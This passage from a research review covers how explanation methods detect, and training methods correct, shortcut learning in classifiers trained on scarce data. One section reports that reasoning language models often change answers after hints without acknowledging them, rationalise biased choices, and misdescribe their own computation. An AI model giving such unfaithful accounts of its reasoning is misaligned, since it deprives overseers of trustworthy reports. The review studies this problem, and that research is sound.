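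When they tested only the six parts of the hand, the scores for the two kinds of model did not differ significantly. An auditor who had never thought of the tag would have seen only these scores. The scores may still have differed, but they contained no obvious warning. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps.

One way to avoid having to name concepts is to cut images into segments automatically and treat groups of similar segments as concepts. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether common segmentation programs would separate out the planted features. The programs isolated the tag in only 25% of the tested examples and were ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

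The third kind of explanation ranked training images by their influence on a prediction. When the test image had a tag, the spurious model's most influential training images included more tagged ones, but a developer would have to choose a tagged test image and notice what the top-ranked images had in common. A standard quality check, the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image, would have been misleading. Because all the tagged training images came from one class, this share rose when the model relied on the planted feature, which made the ranking look more sensible.

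### Two hundred people judge a model

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study, because similarity scores cannot measure what people would notice. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend using a dog breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some were warned about possible spurious features. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

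| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the spurious model only when they had been warned that it might have a shortcut and were shown TCAV explanations, which brought the median down to 2. Heat maps did not lead them to reject it even with the warning.

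Without a warning, all three explanations still lowered the median rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. SmoothGrad and TCAV left the median for the normal model at 4, so they may have helped people tell the models apart. Influential images lowered both ratings, which suggests general distrust. But a rating of 3 would probably not stop anyone from deploying a model, and a lower rating does not show that a participant had noticed the planted feature.

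The 200 people in the warned and unwarned groups combined included 30 machine learning researchers, 21 practitioners, 50 others who were very familiar with the subject, 47 who knew a little about it, and 52 who had no familiarity with it. About half had trained a model before. The study is therefore better evidence about people in general than about engineers who audit models professionally. It also used pictures of dog breeds, and most people can judge which parts of those pictures should matter. With X-rays, a radiologist might do better and an engineer who knows little about bones might do worse.

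These results are much less encouraging than those of the wolf and husky study, but the students in that study had an easier task because both errors they saw suggested that the model was relying on snow.

Other user studies that Adebayo and colleagues review were also discouraging. In one, layer-wise relevance propagation helped people understand an image classifier but was of limited use for predicting its output on new images. In another, people struggled to find errors in a linear model of house prices, even though they could read its coefficients.

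### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations often contain information about an unknown shortcut, but in a form people do not perceive. They first question the earlier measures. They constructed ideal heat maps, which highlighted a planted stripe if the model used it and the object if the model did not, and compared them with maps of random noise. On Adebayo and colleagues' unknown-feature measure, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996.

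The measure therefore barely separated a perfect explanation from a useless one. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity below 0.00023 for two random images, so the index can give very different values for noise in different set-ups, and a scale of "weak" and "high" similarity that suits one experiment may be meaningless in another.

Cardozo and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which a second network replaces the human examiner. For each planted feature, they trained 100 spurious models and 100 clean ones on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained the second network on explanations from 70 models of each kind to tell whether an explanation came from a spurious model, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing would give 50%.

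Integrated Gradients produced the heat maps, and a method that traces influence through training identified the influential images. A third method predicted concepts from a model's activations. In each table cell, the first figure is for flat shapes and the second is for coloured 3D shapes.

| Planted feature | Heat maps | Influential images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 79.9% / 100% | 88.7% / 67.5% | 71.5% / 59.5% |
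| Vertical stripe | 83.1% / 99.6% | 88.1% / 86.7% | 70.7% / 72.0% |
| Noise over the whole image | 71.7% / 98.7% | 79.5% / 70.3% | 74.4% / 56.9% |

Every figure is above 50%. The most surprising results came from images that did not contain the planted feature and belonged to classes unrelated to it. On heat maps of these images, the second network was still at least 98.4% accurate for the 3D shapes, but only 59.0% to 68.9% accurate for the flat shapes. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the 3D maps that a person could use, but they did not test this with human participants.

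This is good evidence that training on a spurious feature can leave traces throughout a model's explanations, but weaker evidence that a developer could use those traces. The second network learned from 140 models already labelled as spurious or clean, and the test models had the same planted feature as the training models. A developer with one model and an unknown shortcut has no such collection. To be useful, a detector trained on planted squares would have to recognise a different, real shortcut, which is a much harder task. Even if it succeeded, it would show only that something was wrong, and the developer would still have to identify the shortcut.

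The two papers are therefore more compatible than their titles suggest. A heat map may contain the information even if nobody who looks at it can use it.

### Planted words

Attribution methods for text score words instead of pixels. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (*Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, 2021) tested such methods by planting artificial words, such as "#0" and "#1", in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest shortcut, one planted word determined the label. In the second, the word determined the label only if another planted word was also present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two planted words.

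They added enough altered examples to make each dataset 20% larger, then trained an LSTM and a newer network, the 2018 language model BERT. These networks were almost 100% accurate on test examples labelled by the shortcut, while networks trained on the original data were right only half the time on the same examples. Planting the shortcuts reduced average accuracy on the original test sets by 0.6 percentage points or less, so ordinary validation would not have raised suspicion.

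For long film reviews, the table shows precision, the share of top-ranked words that belonged to the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues counted the top word for the single-word shortcut and the top two for the others.

| Method | BERT: single word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: single word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
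| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

No method was best for both networks. The size of the gradient worked very well for BERT but typically found only one of the two words for the LSTM. In the online comments, a reader would have had to go down to the 26th-ranked word on average to find both words of the in-context shortcut. A developer who saw only the first word could easily misunderstand the rule.

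Results also depended on small settings, such as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. The row for BERT uses a baseline of mask tokens, which stand for hidden words. Precision for the single word fell from 0.99 to 0.59 with a baseline of zeros, and to 0.28 with padding tokens. All three baselines are reasonable, and a developer who doesn't know the shortcut cannot check which one works.

Bastings and colleagues recommend guessing what type of shortcut a model might have learned, planting one of that type, and choosing the explanation method that best finds it. This is sensible for confirming a suspicion, but it helps with discovery only if the guess is right. Precision also does not measure whether a reader would recognise the problem. They would notice "#0" at once, but might see nothing wrong with an actor's name at the top of the list.

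### Automated audits

Recent methods use programs to propose and test possible shortcuts, so nobody needs to suspect a particular one. For example, Bolaños and colleagues planted laughter as a shortcut for recognising applause, then used automatic captions of important sounds to reveal that a classifier relied on it. They did not have to specify the planted sound in their program.

*UNMASK* (2026) describes an audit for text classifiers that screens candidate features before testing them on altered texts. Suppose the candidate is the word "amazing", which usually appears in positive reviews. The screen takes the training reviews that contain "amazing" but are negative, and calculates how often the model still predicts "positive":

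rate = P(prediction = positive | "amazing" is present, true label ≠ positive)

The program then compares this rate with the rate for reviews without the word. If the first rate is significantly higher, the program keeps the word for the next stage, in which it changes the text and runs the model again. It discards the other candidate words.

The screen can't test a word without counterexamples, which small datasets often lack. Suppose the model predicts "positive" for 12 of 40 negative reviews with "amazing" and for 100 of 1,000 reviews in the control group. The difference between 30% and 10% gives a z-score of about 4, which is strong evidence. If there were only four counterexamples and the model got one wrong, the z-score would be about 1, too low for the screen to flag the word.

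Memorization is also a problem because the screen uses training data. A text classifier that had memorized the counterexamples, as Sagawa and colleagues' large image networks did, would make no errors on them, so the screen would discard a word that misleads the model on new reviews. Running the screen on held-out examples would avoid this, but a small dataset will have even fewer counterexamples to hold out.

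### A language model's account of its own reasoning

Large language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text may not accurately explain how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought. They estimate that 21.7% depend on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation.

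Researchers often test whether a model's reasoning reveals a shortcut by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

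*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 498 questions and 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Hints written in words changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This share depended strongly on which hint was used.

| Source of the hint | Changed answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% |
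| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not consistently better. The figures also depend on how the reasoning is judged. Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge for the figures above, while a combination of keyword rules and three other language models gave 82.6% overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

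People who read only the final answer are much less likely to see signs of the hint. A rough keyword count found such signs in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also argues that simple word checks can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. Barez and colleagues accept that these tests can overstate the problem, but they consider any notable rate of unfaithful reasoning dangerous.

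### Correlations learned in training

A model can refer to a hint because the hint is in the prompt, but a correlation learned in training is stored in the model's weights. The prompt may contain nothing that reveals the correlation, and the model may not be able to report it. Young's 69.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often models would disclose learned shortcuts. Still, models left many hints unacknowledged, which suggests that a developer should not take a model's silence about a shortcut as evidence that there is none.

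An older experiment is closer to learning from a small dataset, because the models had to infer the correlation from examples, though these were in the prompt rather than in training data. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. They never mentioned the position in their reasoning and instead justified the wrong answers.

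Barez and colleagues also report a case that does involve training, in which researchers traced the internal computation Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table, using features for sums of numbers near those values. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described ordinary addition with carrying. The example shows that a model's description can leave out a procedure it learned in training, although this procedure was not a spurious correlation, because it gave the right answer for a good reason.

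*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) studies spurious correlations between sentence structure and subject area that models learn in training. It measures the models' dependence on these correlations through their behaviour and does not test reasoning models, so it does not show whether a chain of thought would have mentioned them.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) combine an automated audit of language models with a check of their stated reasoning. They gave seven models job, loan and university applications to accept or reject. For each task, another language model read 30 applications and proposed factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, the audit then created two versions of each application, one with more of the factor and one with less, and compared the decisions.

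The test counts only pairs in which the decision changes. If the factor has no effect, about as many decisions should change in one direction as in the other. A factor counts as an unverbalized bias if the imbalance is statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors tested, and the reasoning cites the factor in at most 30% of the changed pairs.

In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or roughly 90 more approvals per 2,500 applications. It mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as decisive in one version but said good credit outweighed them in the other. The audit also found effects that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as a four-point preference for Spanish speakers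 in one model's hiring decisions.

The audit does not trace these effects to the training data, and whether they are spurious depends on the task, since speaking Spanish is a real qualification for some jobs. The effects are also small, and only 67% had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. Altering the applications can also create new problems, such as an unlikely combination of name and religion.

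Still, the audit comes closer to discovering an unsuspected shortcut than reading the reasoning does, because it changes the input and measures the result. But it can test only the factors the first language model proposes. After reading 30 loan applications, that model may well propose religion or writing style, but it is unlikely to propose an accidental pattern that makes no sense to a reader, the kind small datasets tend to produce.

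## Correcting the model when counterexamples are scarce

Once a developer knows that a model relies on a shortcut, the most reliable remedy is to collect more counterexamples. If only a few exist, the developer can give them more weight in training, or change the model or its training data based on what an explanation method has revealed.

### Giving rare groups more weight

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues developed the usual training algorithm in the 2019 paper that introduced Waterbirds. It looks for

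θ̂ = arg min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where g is a group, such as landbirds on water, and the sum runs over its n_g examples. A model that gets every landbird on water wrong has a high loss, however rare those pictures are. In practice, the program trains on all groups at every step and raises the weight of those with high losses. It can also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant. With C = 1, this adds 0.05 for a group of 392 images and 0.35 for a group of eight, which shifts more weight to the small group.

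A large network can memorize a group of eight images, so Sagawa and colleagues combined Group DRO with strong regularization and early stopping.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a trained model, on a small set with equal numbers from every group. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the core feature and that the last layer gives the spurious one too much weight. In the bird model, DFR would change a, the weight on the shape score, and b, the weight on the spurious feature's score, but not how the network calculates either score. The smallest of the four groups limits the size of the set, so a group of eight images allows only 32. DFR's developers used a set a quarter the size of the training set, and they recommend using images that the model has not trained on.

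Both methods need group labels, so somebody has to know what the spurious feature is and record which images have it. Group DRO needs these labels for every training image, and DFR needs them for enough images to build the balanced set.

### Penalizing the use of a marked region

Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), a method from 2017, uses a mask instead of group labels. A person marks the part of each image that should not matter, such as the corner with the tag, and training penalizes the model if its output is sensitive to those pixels. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, give the loss as

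loss = −Σₙ ln ŷₙ + λ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ ln ŷₙₖ)² + γ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the ordinary loss, where ŷₙ is the model's probability for the correct class of image n. In the second term, Aₙᵢ is 1 if pixel i is in the marked region and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability for class k. The third term penalizes large weights.

Suppose a logistic regression gives the tag a weight of 3 and predicts the disease with probability 0.95. The gradient for the tag is 3 × (1 − 2 × 0.95), or −2.7, so the tag adds 7.29λ to the loss. If the probability stayed the same, reducing the weight to 0.3 would cut this penalty by 99%. The developer has to choose λ carefully. On images of digits with a grey patch in one corner, Koebler and colleagues found that accuracy improved as λ rose to about 100,000, but dropped sharply at higher values.

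RRR works without counterexamples because the mask marks the tag as irrelevant. But someone has to draw a mask for each image, and a mask can't separate a colour cast from the tissue it covers.

### Suppressing a direction in the activations

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced, can handle a colour cast because it works on a network's internal activations. It needs a sample of images with labels for whether each has the spurious feature. From these, the developer computes a concept activation vector v, the direction in one layer's activations that corresponds to the feature. One formula that copes well with noise is

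v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

where a stands for the activations and q is 1 for images with the feature and 0 for the others. For a yes-or-no feature, this is simply the difference between the average activations of the two sets. The images should all come from one class, because otherwise v will partly reflect the difference between the classes.

The projective version, P-ClArC, scales v to a length of 1 and removes the feature from every image's activations:

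a′ = a − [v · (a − z)] v

Here z is the average for images without the feature. Suppose a layer has one activation for the disease and one for the tag, and z is (1, 0), the average for sick patients without a tag. If v is (0, 1), a sick patient with a tag moves from (1, 1) to (1, 0), as intended. If v is wrong, say (0.6, 0.8), the same patient moves to (0.52, 0.36), so the model loses about half of the evidence of disease and keeps about a third of the tag. A healthy patient without a tag, who should stay at (0, 0), moves to (0.36, 0.48). *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) calls such loss of valid information "collateral damage".

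A small sample makes such errors likely. If a layer has 1,000 independent neurons, and eight images have the feature while 392 do not, the rough estimate used earlier for concept vectors gives a similarity of only 0.26 between v and the true direction.

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) trains the model further instead of editing its activations. It adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

λ × (∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)²

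where f(a) is the list of class outputs and m gives each class a weight. The penalty is large if a small step in the direction of the spurious feature changes the output a great deal. Setting a class's weight to zero exempts it, which is useful if the feature is spurious for one class but relevant to another.

### Adding relabelled counterfactuals

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) creates the missing counterexamples. A generative model edits each image just enough to change the biased model's prediction, and an expert then labels the new image with its true class.

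For example, the generator might turn the forest behind a landbird into a lake, and the model might change its prediction to "waterbird". If the expert says that it is still a landbird, the program adds the picture to the training set with that label. If the generator has turned the bird itself into a duck, the expert agrees with the model, and the program discards the picture because it would probably only add to a majority group. The developer then trains the model further on the enlarged set and can repeat the process. The share of new images on which the expert agrees with the model, called feedback accuracy, should rise as the model stops using the shortcut.

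The expert only needs to know how to do the original task, not what the shortcut is. CFKD can also work with no counterexamples, whereas Group DRO and DFR need images from every group, and ClArC needs at least one class that includes images both with and without the feature. But a generator trained on the same skewed images may not be able to change the background without also changing the bird.

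A simpler approach is to cover part of the image. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, look for regions whose removal pushes the model towards a competing class, fill them with blurred or average content, and train on the result with the original label. No expert checks the images. Covering a tag this way would help, but covering a duck on a pond would train the model to rely on the pond. The method, which includes a filter meant to preserve the image's meaning, improved accuracy on several variants of ImageNet, but the experiments did not test it on scarce data.

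### A comparison with eight counterexamples per group

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD on small datasets. They built four of the tasks themselves:

| Task | Core feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
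| Smiling (CelebA) | Smile | Opacity of a watermark |
| Blond (CelebA) | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer in a tissue image | Colour cast of the hospital |

Each task had two versions, both with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of each class, which left two minority groups with eight training and two validation images each. In the asymmetric version, the feature was split evenly in one class and 98% to 2% in the other, leaving only one such minority group.

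The ninth dataset, Follicles, has a natural confound. It contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, and the task is to tell early ones from growing ones by their layers of cells. Growing follicles are usually larger, but size is not a valid criterion. The smallest group is the 117 small growing follicles, 93 of which were in the training set.

For each dataset, Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 network from scratch with ERM and applied every method to it. The table shows average group accuracy (%) on test images, with true group labels given to the methods that need them.

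| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
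| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD performed best on six of the nine datasets. Its average gain over the uncorrected model was about 19 points, compared with 14 for RR-ClArC, 11 for P-ClArC, 7 for Group DRO and 4 for DFR. On symmetric Squares, where the uncorrected model relied almost entirely on the background, CFKD raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 88.3%, while Group DRO raised it to 50.3% and DFR to 4.8%.

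CFKD did not help on asymmetric Camelyon17. Average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on the same data to 75.6%.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

The "expert" in these experiments was another network, which Delzer and Bender had trained on data with equal groups. Its judgements therefore drew on unbiased data that the other methods never received. A developer who had such data could train on it directly. A human expert could provide the same information, but would have to judge 4,000 images, because the program made four counterfactuals for each of the 1,000 images in a constructed dataset. At five seconds per image, this would take about five and a half hours, and the expert might make mistakes on unfamiliar generated tissue. Recording the spurious feature in the original images would take a quarter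 as many judgements, but the expert would have to know which feature to record.

DFR was at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender took its balanced set from the training images, instead of holding some back, to give every method the same data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of those images correctly, so the loss was tiny and retraining changed very little. On Follicles, DFR had 372 images, and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. There, DFR finished just 1.2 points behind CFKD. This suggests that the shortage of new images held DFR back at least as much as the method itself did.

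Restricting the changes to the last layer may also have hurt the results, because earlier layers can encode much of a shortcut, as Tsoy and Konstantinov found. Group DRO, by contrast, can change every layer. Developers normally use it from the start of training, but Delzer and Bender applied it to a finished model, whose losses were often already close to zero.

Choosing settings was unreliable for every method except CFKD, which used feedback accuracy instead of group accuracy on the validation set. With two validation images in a minority group, one image changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points. A model that classifies half of all minority images correctly has a one in 16 chance of getting all four minority images in a symmetric validation set right. If a developer tries 100 settings that produce models no better than this, and their results are independent, about six will get all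 four right by chance.

This problem led to worse choices of settings. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, the validation images favoured editing an early layer, but editing a middle layer worked best on the test images. On Follicles, computing the vector differently would have raised P-ClArC's test result from 76.6% to 81.1%, but the validation images did not favour that method.

In a second round of experiments, Delzer and Bender replaced the true group labels with labels from SpRAy, which sorts heat maps into clusters. On symmetric Squares, the new labels were almost identical, yet RR-ClArC's average group accuracy rose from 79.6% to 86.8%. If noise can shift results by about seven points, CFKD's lead is clear on only three of the six datasets it won: symmetric Squares, symmetric Smiling and asymmetric Blond. Bender helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by another research group would be valuable.

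The advantage of not needing group labels is better established, because SpRAy gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets: asymmetric Smiling, both versions of Blond, and symmetric Camelyon17. For symmetric Smiling, only six of the 30 images it put in one minority group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender outlined the clusters by hand. They already knew what the spurious feature was, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results.

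In the small Camelyon17 sample, the few images with a black bar across them all happened to belong to one class, so SpRAy grouped the images by this bar instead of by colour cast. On Blond, it often grouped images by background colour. These clusters may well show real additional shortcuts, but a developer who mistook them for the intended shortcut would correct the wrong feature. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8% on Follicles, lower than the uncorrected model.

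### Labelling with the model's help

Reveal2Revise is a framework for finding a shortcut, representing it inside the model, removing it and testing the model again. Pahde and colleagues extended it to reduce the labelling work. A person starts with a few images that have the artefact, such as a ruler beside a mole, and the program computes a concept vector v from them. It then gives every other image the score

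score = v · a(x)

where a(x) stands for the image's activations. The person checks the images with the highest scores and corrects their labels, and the program computes a better vector. Near the top of these rankings, Pahde and colleagues found rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest X-rays that the existing labels had missed.

The program can also use the vector to produce a heat map of the artefact, which can serve as a mask for RRR. But for a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, the networks responded only to the border, so the masks missed most of the area. Pahde and colleagues did not use RRR for a change in brightness, because it has no location to mask.

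To test corrections, the researchers added an artefact to training images from one class and measured accuracy on clean test images and on images from every class with the artefact added. The results below are for ResNet-50 with a version of P-ClArC that edits activations only when the artefact seems to be present.

| Images | Artefact | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Black circle | 87% | 60% |
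| Digestive tract | Timestamp | 97% | 92% |
| Chest X-rays | Extra brightness | 81% | 76% |

Every correction method tested improved accuracy on images with the artefact, but a 27-point gap remained in the skin result. Some of that gap may come from the circle hiding part of the image. The framework still needs a domain expert to decide whether an unusual cluster is a shortcut or a rare but valid sign of disease.

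### A vision-language model as the judge

Koebler and colleagues (CVPR 2026) use a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, to make these judgements. An expert writes a short description of each class, such as what an arthritic knee looks like, but does not have to mark any images.

The program picks the training images on which the small model is most confident, since shortcuts tend to produce confident predictions. It computes an attribution map for each image and clusters the positive scores by location. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, receives the image, the clusters, the correct label and the expert's description, and assesses in writing whether each cluster covers something relevant. A second call to GPT-4o reduces each assessment to yes or no. The clusters judged irrelevant form the mask for RRR.

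One test used 1,000 knee X-rays, with a letter marking the left or right knee on 50% of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Another used 3,600 skin images, in which half of the benign lesions but only ten of the malignant ones had a coloured bandage nearby. The method improved worst-group accuracy in both tests without reducing overall accuracy. DFR did not help in either. Training on equal-sized groups raised worst-group accuracy even more on the knee X-rays but considerably reduced overall accuracy.

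The choice of judge mattered. The table shows results for the knees, averaged over seven runs. A verdict counts as correct if a cluster that the judge called spurious contains part of the letter.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

The gains had a standard deviation of up to nine points between runs, so the evidence that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4o is weak. The measure of correct verdicts also ignores letters that the judge missed.

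No one had to specify the letters or bandages in advance, so the program could reveal a shortcut the developer did not suspect. False alarms in the heat maps do less harm here than in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, where they made the maps a poor basis for diagnosis. If a map highlights a letter that the model hardly uses, the penalty will have little effect. But if the program wrongly flags the knee itself, the penalty could train the model to ignore signs of arthritis.

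The method is best suited to cues that are visible and separate from the object. GPT-4o could not identify which parts of a knee were relevant, so it would probably miss a shortcut inside the joint, such as the sharpness of the bone's edge. On the skin images, it marked almost everything outside the lesion as irrelevant. This could remove shortcuts nobody had noticed, but it only works if the surrounding skin has no diagnostic value.

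In a user study, 18 people with a background in data science agreed with the judge's choice of clusters in 88% of cases and found the maps closer to their expectations after the correction in 86%. The 86% figure is weak evidence that the model no longer uses the shortcut, and the gain in worst-group accuracy is better evidence, because RRR directly trains the model to have small gradients in the masked regions.

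### Switching off sparse features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so switching off the neurons that respond to water might also remove information about birds. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of features h, most of them close to zero for any one input, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. It learns by minimising

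loss = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² + λ (1/M) Σᵢ Σⱼ |hᵢⱼ|

where M is the number of inputs and x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction of xᵢ. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features inactive. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one recognisable thing.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) used such features to correct a text classifier without any counterexamples, with a procedure called SHIFT. The classifier used a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, and in its training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The researchers identified the sparse features that most affected its output, looked at the texts that activated each one, and switched off the features related to gender. After they retrained it without these features, the classifier was about as accurate on balanced data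 as one trained on balanced data.

SHIFT works only if the shortcut has features of its own and a person can recognise them. Gender is easy to recognise in a biography, but an accidental pattern in 20 examples might not be. Later results for sparse features have been mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers built on these features in several difficult settings, including scarce data, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods.

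In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues applied a similar idea to images. They used a small set of images with group labels to choose which features to remove, instead of asking a person to interpret the features. They calculated the correlation between each feature's activation and the presence of the shortcut, then set the 1% of features with the highest correlations to zero. They left the classifier's weights unchanged. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 25 labelled images per group.

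| Data and network | Uncorrected | DFR | Equal-sized groups | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 45.2% | 52.8% |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 27.7% | 74.9% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 53.1% | 41.2% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 59.0% | 83.3% |

The sparse autoencoder method did much better than the others on skin lesions with ResNet-50, but worse on Waterbirds with AlexNet, an older network. More labels reduced its advantage. With 200 labels per group, DFR reached 73.0% on skin lesions with ResNet-50, close to the sparse autoencoder's 74.8%, and outperformed it with AlexNet.

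The labelled images don't have to include the rarest group. On the skin images, Ahsan and colleagues also tried using only benign lesions, 25 with a bandage and 25 without, and worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 was still 74.3%. A hospital could easily collect these images, whereas malignant lesions with a bandage were scarce in the training data. However, only the group labels were scarce in this experiment, because the classifier and the autoencoder both learned from the full training set. An autoencoder trained on only a few hundred images might not separate the bandage from the lesion as well.

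Accuracy rose sharply when Ahsan and colleagues switched off the first few features and then stayed level until they had switched off more than 70%. They interpret this as a stable separation between shortcut and core features, but it could also mean that the classifier hardly used most of the features.
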